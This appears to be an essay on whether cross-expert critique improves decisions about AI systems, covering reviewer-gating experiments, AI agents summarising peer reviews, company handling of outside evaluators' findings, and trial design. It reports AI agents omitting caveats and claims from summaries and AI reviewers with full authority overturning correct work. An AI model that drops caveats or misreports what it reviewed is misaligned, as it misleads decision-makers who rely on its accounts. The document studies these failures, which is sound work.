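
| Tasks and reviewer | First proposal was best | First proposal broke a condition | First proposal complied but wasn't best |
|---|---|---|---|
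| Policies, Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Policies, Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios, Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios, Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

The gate blocks every change to a compliant proposal, so it was certain in advance not to spoil the best option or improve a mediocre one. Ali learned how much this mattered. With full authority, each reviewer replaced 85 of the 96 best policies with worse ones. On portfolios, though, Mistral with full authority found the best option in most of the cases where the first proposal complied but was not the best, and the gate blocked all of those improvements.

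Which rule works better depends on how good the first proposals are. Among policies that break no condition, the gate does better if the share of proposals that are already the best exceeds 2.3% with Qwen as reviewer or 6.6% with Mistral. For portfolios, the thresholds are 46% with Qwen and 68% with Mistral.

Ali also had the models write their own policy proposals. Mistral got only 4 of 96 right. As a reviewer with full authority, it then spoiled all four and corrected six others. The total still rose to six because there were so few right answers to lose. Qwen started with eight right, spoiled seven and corrected two, which left three. With the gate, it would have ended with nine.

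Ali gave reviewers an explicit choice to retain a proposal, replace it or escalate, but this did not make them reliably keep good work and fix bad work. Qwen retained all 48 of the best policies but fixed only 27 of 48 violations. Mistral fixed 47 of 48 violations but replaced all 48 of the best policies with worse ones. Neither model escalated any case.

The models were small and chose from tables with known answers, so the percentages can't be applied to human specialists. Ali also didn't test advice, which would need a third party to accept or reject it. But the argument for limiting a critic's power to replace decisions doesn't depend on the exact figures. Ali thinks gates suit duties that someone can check from a short record, such as a spending limit or a rule about who may authorise an action. Full authority is easier to defend when first proposals are rarely right and the reviewer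 has proved better at the task. Ali also suggests an untested mixture in which reviewers act alone on verifiable violations and refer other changes to a vote or a person.

The benefits office could adopt something similar. If its rules forbid any change of bank details without a caseworker's approval, a security critic who demonstrates such a change could block the release. A critic who thinks the rating should be "medium risk" instead of "low risk" would give advice but could not block the release.

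However, a gate protects only written duties. If the office has no written rule on appeals, the governance critic has no grounds for a veto, even though the missing appeal is one of the most serious faults in the example. Limiting critics' vetoes is therefore safe only if their advice reaches the decision-maker intact.

### What summaries leave out

Few decision-makers will read three reports and six critiques, so someone has to summarise them. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI models this task and changed the material they had to summarise.

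One experiment used peer reviews of 118 papers that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had clearly accepted or rejected. For each paper, the researchers had a model write three vague reviews that argued against the conference's decision and one detailed review that supported it. An agent acting as area chair read the paper and all the reviews, then made a recommendation. A second agent, acting as program chair, made the final decision.

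The program chair sided with the vague majority 48% of the time, ranging from 20% with Claude Opus 5 to 71% with GLM-5.3. When the agents saw only the paper, they still disagreed with the conference 31% of the time, and they may sometimes have been right. The reviews therefore account for about 17 of the 48 points. They had no effect on Claude Opus 5's rate on average, but raised GLM-5.3's by 47 points.

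The number of reviewers on each side clearly mattered to some models, though. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, agents followed two vague reviews over one detailed one 28% of the time, three over one 53% of the time, and four over one 62% of the time. Removing the reviewers' scores from the main experiment hardly changed the results, so the agents were responding to the reviewers' arguments and not just to their low scores.

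When the reviews were split two against two, the agents preferred the side with more detailed reviews. They sided with detailed reviews that opposed the conference's decision 51% of the time, compared with 31% when they had only the paper. This preference mostly helps a specialist with a well-documented objection, but it can also make a detailed false objection persuasive.

The program chair agent had all the same documents as the area chair agent but agreed with its recommendation in 933 of 944 cases, so the area chair effectively made the decisions. Whoever summarizes the critiques for a client will probably have similar influence, and the client should choose that person as carefully as the critics.

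Xie and colleagues then reminded the agents of their duties, for instance telling the program chair to override a recommendation that only tallied votes. With these reminders, agents followed the vague majority 28% of the time, slightly less often than they would have agreed with it from the paper alone. But their agreement with a detailed majority that supported the conference's decision also fell, from 99% to 91%.

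Agents also dropped caveats in another experiment, where they wrote reports for UK parliamentary inquiries from witnesses' written evidence. Two of the claims each came with two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted scope. When agents cited one of these claims, they dropped both limitations 47% of the time, or 33% with a reminder of their duties. Three human annotators' estimates of the overall share ranged from 14% to 85%, so these figures are better for comparing models and prompts than as exact rates. Without the reminder, the agents also left out more than half of the claims.

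A summary that omits a caveat can introduce an error that neither the author nor the critics made. If the security team says it switched off the approval step for its tests, but the summary includes only the 1.5% attack success rate, the decision-maker will apply that figure to the wrong system.

Agents rarely repeated a false statement that they could check. When Xie and colleagues misstated a procedural fact in one side's arguments in US Supreme Court cases, only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings repeated it as true. The correct version was in the case file, and the agents may have remembered some of the cases. But without a reminder, they openly corrected the error in only 9% of rulings, so readers would seldom have learned of it.

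Human investigators face this problem when they delegate reading to AI. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a July 2026 security incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that these agents often left out key details, got things wrong or were overconfident.

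Whoever summarizes the critiques can attach the original objections and let each critic check how the summary describes theirs. This takes each critic perhaps half an hour and catches lost caveats before anyone acts on the summary.

### Why disagreement should reach the decision-maker

A summary writer will be tempted to settle disagreements on the decision-maker's behalf, which can lead to a worse decision. If the governance specialist thinks caseworkers will catch false changes and the security specialist thinks they won't, the writer might call the risk "medium" as a fair compromise, even though neither specialist believes it is.

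Suppose, with invented figures, that the two views are equally likely to be right. Using the agent saves the office £200,000 if caseworkers catch the false changes and costs it £600,000 if they don't. That is an average loss of £200,000, so an office that knows only the average will refuse. But if a £20,000 trial would show which view is right, the office could run the trial first and use the agent only if caseworkers catch the false changes. It would then have an even chance of saving £200,000, which is an average gain of £80,000 after the cost of the trial. To consider this option, the decision-maker has to know that the specialists disagree, what they disagree about and what would settle it.

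More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want companies to let these evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from company employees'.

There is also evidence that exposure to disagreement makes people think better. Most of it concerns two techniques. In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to attack a plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*,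 report that in past research both techniques worked better than taking an expert's advice without any conflict.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued that a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for a sincere dissenter. In one of her experiments, participants discussed how much compensation someone should get. Each participant saw that two others shared their preference for a low sum while a third wanted a high one. Some believed the third person was sincere, and others believed the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) explains that the arguments were identical and written in advance. Any difference in the participants' thinking therefore had to come from whether they thought the dissenter was sincere. The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already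 held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed this up by varying what people knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Some groups knew it matched the assigned role, some knew it didn't, and others didn't know what it was. A sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, surprisingly even the one who really held the assigned view. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

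These results are compatible with Schwenk's. An assigned critic seems to be better than none, and a sincere critic seems to be better than an assigned one. For cross-expert critique, that favours using a governance specialist who actually objects over asking a security colleague or an AI model to play that role. It also means the summary should name the critic and say whether they still hold the objection. Readers can dismiss "some might argue that this is unsafe" more easily than "our governance reviewer still thinks this is unsafe".

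But dissent alone doesn't always improve decisions. In the student-president experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups did no better when their members began with conflicting preferences, because they still failed to share facts that only one member knew. De Dreu and Weingart cite a later experiment in which teams whose members disagreed beforehand made better decisions. None of these experiments involved specialists reading one another's reports, and Nemeth measured people's thoughts and ideas more than the quality of a final choice.

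### Whether companies act on outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, provides the best available evidence on what companies do about findings. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that could indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of companies' own safety frameworks.

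Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate fix in response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

The researchers counted a response to a serious finding only if it was a mitigation that the company published and attributed to that finding. The 154 findings without one (86%) were therefore not necessarily ignored, and could include problems that companies fixed quietly or findings they convincingly rebutted in public. Security teams often have good reasons not to publicize repairs, but this leaves outsiders, including the evaluators who have to decide what to test next, unable to tell quiet repairs from neglected warnings. Requiring companies to mark every serious finding as accepted, rebutted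 or open would remove much of this uncertainty. The researchers recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, drawing on oversight in other industries such as drugs, transport and finance.

Companies can also influence which findings become public. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic itself has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

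Editorial control threatens unwelcome objections more directly. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators inside their companies could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that METR will publish its own results. A new evaluator, which has no reputation to protect it if it complains, has less freedom than METR.

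OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they can talk to. Assessors who can't choose whom to interview may never hear from employees who disagree with the official account.

Judging by the extracts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, one of the four, Apollo Research, has better terms on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know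 that a question remains open.

A contract can't fully protect a critic who wants to be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard doesn't cover pending job offers and can't address the influence companies have by controlling future access. The argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any evaluator has softened a finding. Such evidence is hard to imagine, because an objection that a critic decides not to make leaves no record.

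## How to test whether critique improves decisions

The benefits office wants critique to improve its decision about its agent. Better decisions are hard to measure, so people who study reviews usually measure something easier, such as how many faults reviewers find or whether readers like the reviews. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of cross-expert critique of AI assessments. The closest work is probably *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which describes a single review with no comparison group.

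### Objections, errors, reports and decisions

Critique can produce more objections, more true errors found, a better report or a better decision. Any of these can improve without the next.

A critic that raises more objections doesn't always find more errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) had AI systems review ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 of the errors without its reasoning mode, and made 512 comments and caught 71 with it. The five-error gap is too small to mean much, but the 192 extra comments didn't help find the planted errors. Across all the systems, those that commented more tended to catch more errors, so the number of objections is still a weak sign of a good critic.

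A critic can also find an error without improving the report. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that detected 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. It noted some of the other errors in its log but left them out of its final review. A human critic might also leave out a doubt that seems too small to mention, and an author who receives an objection may reject it or fix the problem badly.

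Finally, a better report may not change the decision. If the security author corrects the agent's attack success rate from 1.5% to 1.6%, the office will probably make the same decision. Critique can also improve the decision without improving the report, because the office may read an objection that the author wrongly dismissed and act on it.

Asking people to rate quality doesn't avoid these problems. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, padded ten reviews of conference papers from an average of 268 words to 755, mostly by repeating things. They randomly gave 458 people either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and people also rated them as better supported by evidence. Critique usually makes a report longer, so a trial that relied on ratings could show an improvement where there was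 none.

### What the largest trials of review measured

The machine-learning conference ICLR hosted one of the largest randomised trials of feedback on reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly divided the conference's papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews were eligible for AI feedback. The AI system sent reviewers private suggestions, which they could ignore. Most suggestions asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific. The feedback cost about 50 cents a review.

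Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked these 100 from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result doesn't apply to all the reviews. Reviewers who made updates added an average of 80 words, which may explain some of the preference.

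The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others. With groups of roughly 7,700 and 3,850 papers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 3.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that the decisions were better, because the share of papers accepted doesn't measure whether the conference chose the better ones.

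In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested two rules on reviewers' use of AI at ICML, a machine-learning conference. From 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, they randomly chose 1,686 and banned the reviewers of those papers from using language models. For the rest, some or all of the reviewers could use models to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer and got slightly higher ratings, but adjusting for length removed half of the difference in ratings.

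These results measure the effect of the rules, not of AI use itself, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a later survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. A trial that compares human critics would have the same problem if some of them quietly asked a model for objections.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) emailed authors AI feedback on about half of 31,020 preprints and counted how many revised versions appeared in the next month. The number rose by 12.55%, but from such a low base that this was only about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The control group received no email, so some of the increase may have come from simply reminding authors about their papers. The researchers found some signs of more substantive revisions, but they didn't measure whether the papers became more accurate.

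Some large projects have no control group. AAAI, another AI conference, gave an AI review to each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). In a survey, authors and committee members said these reviews were useful and, in some respects, better than human reviews. But AAAI couldn't tell whether the AI reviews improved its decisions, because it had no papers without them for comparison.

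### A trial with four arms

Nobody knows for certain which papers a conference should accept, so it is hard to measure whether its decisions are good. Researchers studying AI assessments could avoid this problem by building the systems themselves. For example, they could make several versions of the benefits agent. In one, caseworkers see the claimant's original document and catch false changes, while in another they see only the agent's summary and miss them. The researchers would decide in advance whether the right decision for each version is to deploy, restrict, fix or refuse it.

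They would then prepare a report on each version, planting errors in some and making the others as sound as they can. If every system in the trial deserved refusal, a critic who always demanded refusal would appear to perform very well.

Each report would go at random to one of four arms.

| Arm | What happens before the decision | What a comparison with the previous arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | Nothing | – |
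| Extra time | The author rechecks the report for as many hours as a critique and reply would take | Whether more work is enough |
| Critic from the same field | A security specialist reviews a security report, and the author replies | Whether a second person helps |
| Critic from another field | A governance specialist reviews it, and the author replies | Whether a different field helps |

The extra-time arm is necessary, though easy to leave out, because people and models often change their minds when they look again, as the GPT-4o agents did when they reconsidered alone. The arm with a critic from the same field is just as necessary, and the Spanish trial of statistical reviewers had no such arm.

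An author would notice errors planted in their own report. One solution is to give the altered report to another specialist and say that its author has left and that the specialist must now check, correct and defend it. Specialists may give up inherited claims more readily than their own, so this method would probably make critique look somewhat more effective than it is.

Each arm should have several critics, since a trial with one governance specialist would mainly test that person. All critics should have the same access to evidence. The decision-makers should be people who make such choices in their jobs, and none should see the same system twice.

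If AI models write any of the critiques, the researchers also have to keep the model version fixed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends this, along with monitoring for unauthorised AI use and registering the analysis plan before collecting data. The guidelines are for trials of how AI affects people's performance, but the same precautions make sense here. The plan should name the share of right decisions as the main outcome. Otherwise the researchers could measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever improved.

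### Planting errors and judging objections

The planted errors should cover all the kinds that matter in an assessment. In the security report on the benefits agent, they might look like this.

| Kind of error | What the researchers change |
|---|---|
| Factual error | The report gives 3 successful attacks where the logs show 13 |
| Faulty measure | An attack counts as a failure if the agent displays a warning, even when it changes the record |
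| Omission | The report no longer mentions that the approval step was off during the tests |
| Overclaim | "We found few successful attacks" becomes "the agent resists attack" |
| Scope error | The results come from an earlier version of the agent |

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes planting overclaims in much the same way, for instance by changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods".

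A trial can't show which kind of critic is better if both find every error, and making the errors hard enough takes several attempts. AI models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, and Litvak got harder ones partly by deleting text. In the final set, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. *FLAWS* (2025) used two models to insert errors in scientific papers and then filtered out the easy ones. The first filter left 84% of one model's errors but only 19% of the other's.

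Errors also differ in importance. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) first altered random sentences in papers, but some of the resulting errors contradicted a paper's main claim while others concerned trivial details. They then mapped how each paper's statements supported one another and graded every error by how many steps it was from a main claim. AI reviewers found a larger share of the errors close to a main claim than of those further away. In a trial of critique, researchers could grade errors by their distance from the decision. The missing approval step could reverse the decision directly, whereas a wrong date in an appendix probably couldn't affect it.

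The researchers can't treat every other objection as false, because the reports will contain natural errors too. Litvak didn't measure false objections, which would have required experts to check each comment. That takes a lot of work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, or between seven and ten minutes on each. Around 8% of the criticisms by each paper's top-rated human reviewer were wrong or unclear, compared with 14–18% for three AI reviewers.

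When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed 85.8% of the time about whether it was correct, but only 59.9% of the time about how significant it was. Judges in a trial of critique should therefore concentrate on whether each criticism is correct. Researchers can learn more about its importance by seeing whether it changes anyone's decision.

Judges shouldn't know which arm an objection came from, but a governance critic's vocabulary would often reveal it. An editor could reduce this problem by rewriting every objection in plain words and the same format. NeurIPS planned similar blinding for a 2026 experiment on AI-assisted reviewing, with senior reviewers assessing reviews without knowing whether the writer had access to AI help. Final decisions are easier to judge than objections because the researchers determined the right decisions beforehand.

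Recording why critics make false objections would also help. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers often rejected correct work because they couldn't tell which option a quoted review was about. This explained about 60% of the false alarms when the quotes were unlabeled and none when they were labeled. Other overseers treated unproven claims as false. A client can fix the first problem by labeling the quotes, but a critic who treats unproven claims as false may need training or replacement.

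### How many assessments the trial needs

Suppose decision-makers are right 70% of the time without critique and 80% of the time with it. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of finding one when there is none. They need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² = 290

assessments in each arm. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

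Four arms would require 1,160 assessments, half of them with a critique. At two working days per critique, the critiques alone would take more than five person-years, which may be why nobody has run this trial. Using shorter reports would greatly reduce that time, but it would be a weaker test of whether critics can find an error buried in a long report.

The researchers could need fewer assessments if they get a decision on each report both without and with critique. In this paired design, only the reports on which the two decisions differ in correctness are informative. Suppose critique turns 15% of all decisions from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. The number of pairs required is

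[1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √(0.20 − 0.10²)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 155

where 0.20 is the share of decisions that change and 0.10 is the net improvement. In a typical trial of this size, critique would improve about 23 decisions and spoil about 8.

The paired design has a drawback whether one person makes both decisions or two people make one each. If the same person decides again after reading the critique, some of the improvement may come from having a second look. The 155 pairs could then show that critique and reconsideration together beat a first decision, but not that critique improves on reconsideration alone. If two different people decide, they may disagree for reasons unrelated to critique. In the extreme case where their mistakes are completely independent, only one of them would be right on 38% of the reports. The researchers would then need about 296 pairs, and the paired design would have no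 advantage.

Real decision-makers can disagree a great deal. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Researchers should therefore start with a small pilot in which two people make decisions from the same reports, and use their rate of disagreement to choose between the designs.

The comparison between critics from the same field and critics from another field is the most relevant one here, but it also needs the largest sample. If same-field critics raised the share of right decisions to 75% and critics from another field raised it to 80%, researchers would need nearly 1,100 assessments in each of those arms to detect the difference reliably. A trial with 290 per arm could show that critique helps, but probably not which kind of critic helps more. It might still show that they find different kinds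 of error, since each report can contain several errors.

Other sensible precautions increase the numbers further. Kelly and colleagues use a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the 290 to about 490. Results from the same critic also tend to be similar. If each critic reviews ten reports and the correlation between results from the same critic is 0.05, the 290 becomes about 420 even at the 5% level.

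The share of right decisions doesn't capture how bad the wrong ones are. Suppose wrongly releasing a system costs £400,000 and wrongly refusing one costs £200,000. A trial arm that is right 80% of the time but whose mistakes are all releases loses an average of £80,000 per decision, while one that is right 75% of the time but whose mistakes are all refusals loses £50,000. Researchers should fix the costs in advance and report both the share of right decisions and the average loss per decision.

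### When nobody knows the right answer

Outside a trial like this, a client seldom knows which decision was right. Several substitutes for that knowledge can each be used to answer part of the question.

Planting errors in ordinary reports can show whether one critic finds more of them than another. It is less useful for estimating how many natural errors critics would find. When Teo and colleagues had people check 50 of their planted contradictions, 34% didn't fit well with the surrounding sentences, which may have made them easier to spot. Planted omissions can also be unrealistic, because deleting a sentence may leave a gap in the text that wouldn't be there if, say, a security author had never thought about appeals.

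Litvak's best system found 71% of the planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result, 71.6%, with papers from eight fields. This agreement suggests that the method is consistent, but it doesn't show that 71% is a good estimate for natural errors, because both studies used planted ones.

Testing critics on reports whose natural errors have since been discovered avoids this problem. Teo and colleagues mention two groups that built tests from withdrawn scientific papers. Researchers could similarly give critics the original versions of AI assessments that their authors later corrected. This would show whether critics can find natural errors, but only the kinds that someone eventually noticed. AI critics may also have read the corrections during training.

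Later incidents are the most direct evidence of a bad decision, but they are too rare for most studies. If 2% of approved systems cause a serious incident within a year and critique halves that, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 approved systems in each group to detect the difference. Incidents also can't reveal a wrongful refusal, because a system that nobody uses can't cause one, so judging decisions by incidents alone would favor refusing everything. Individual incidents are still worth investigating, because the record may show that the decision-maker overruled a critic who had raised the problem.

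An expert panel can judge any report straight away, including whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time. But a panel of security specialists may consider the lack of an appeals process irrelevant, and so reject a correct governance objection. The panel should include people from each field in the trial, as well as someone who knows how the system affects its users. It should also have more evidence than the critics did, or it may repeat their mistakes. Even a good panel can't count errors that all its members overlook, so its verdict is better evidence about the objections critics raised than about the errors they missed.

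### When critique is worth its cost

A client who has estimates of these effects can work out whether to pay for a critique. Its expected value is

*bL* − *hM* − *C* − *D*

where *b* is the chance that it changes a wrong decision into a right one, *L* is the loss this avoids, *h* is the chance that it changes a right decision into a wrong one, *M* is the loss this causes, *C* is the cost of the critique and the author's reply, and *D* is the cost of delay.

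Take the benefits office again, with invented figures. Releasing an unsafe agent would cost £400,000. A good agent would save £200,000 in its first year, so the office loses that much if it wrongly refuses one. The critique and reply cost £5,000 and take two weeks, which delays about £8,000 of savings. If critique has a 15% chance of preventing a wrong release and a 5% chance of causing a wrong refusal, its expected value is

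0.15 × £400,000 − 0.05 × £200,000 − £5,000 − £8,000 = £37,000

The choice depends on how often the office would be wrong without critique. The 15% and 5% came from a trial with many deliberately flawed reports, where 30% of decisions were wrong without critique. Critique corrected half of those and spoiled about 7% of the right decisions. If only 10% of the office's decisions would otherwise be wrong, the same critic would have a 5% chance of improving a decision and about a 6.4% chance of spoiling one. The office would then lose about £6,000 on average by paying for the critique. It would break even if about 13% of its decisions would be wrong without one.

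The result also depends heavily on the possible loss. If an unsafe release would cost £2 million instead of £400,000, the critique would be worth about £74,000, even for an office that is right 90% of the time. For the most dangerous systems, then, even a small chance of preventing a wrong release can justify several critiques. But that conclusion depends mostly on the estimated loss, so the client should check whether it still holds with a much lower estimate.

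Additional critics cost less if they work at the same time as the first, because they don't add to the delay. A second £5,000 critique would pay for itself if it raised the chance of preventing a £400,000 loss by 1.25 percentage points and didn't make any decisions worse. A critic who mostly repeats the first one's objections might not raise the chance by that much.

The office also has to decide whose losses to count. If an attacker redirects a claimant's rent money and the claimant has no way to appeal, the office may lose nothing. A calculation based only on the office's budget would give little weight to the governance critic's most important objection.
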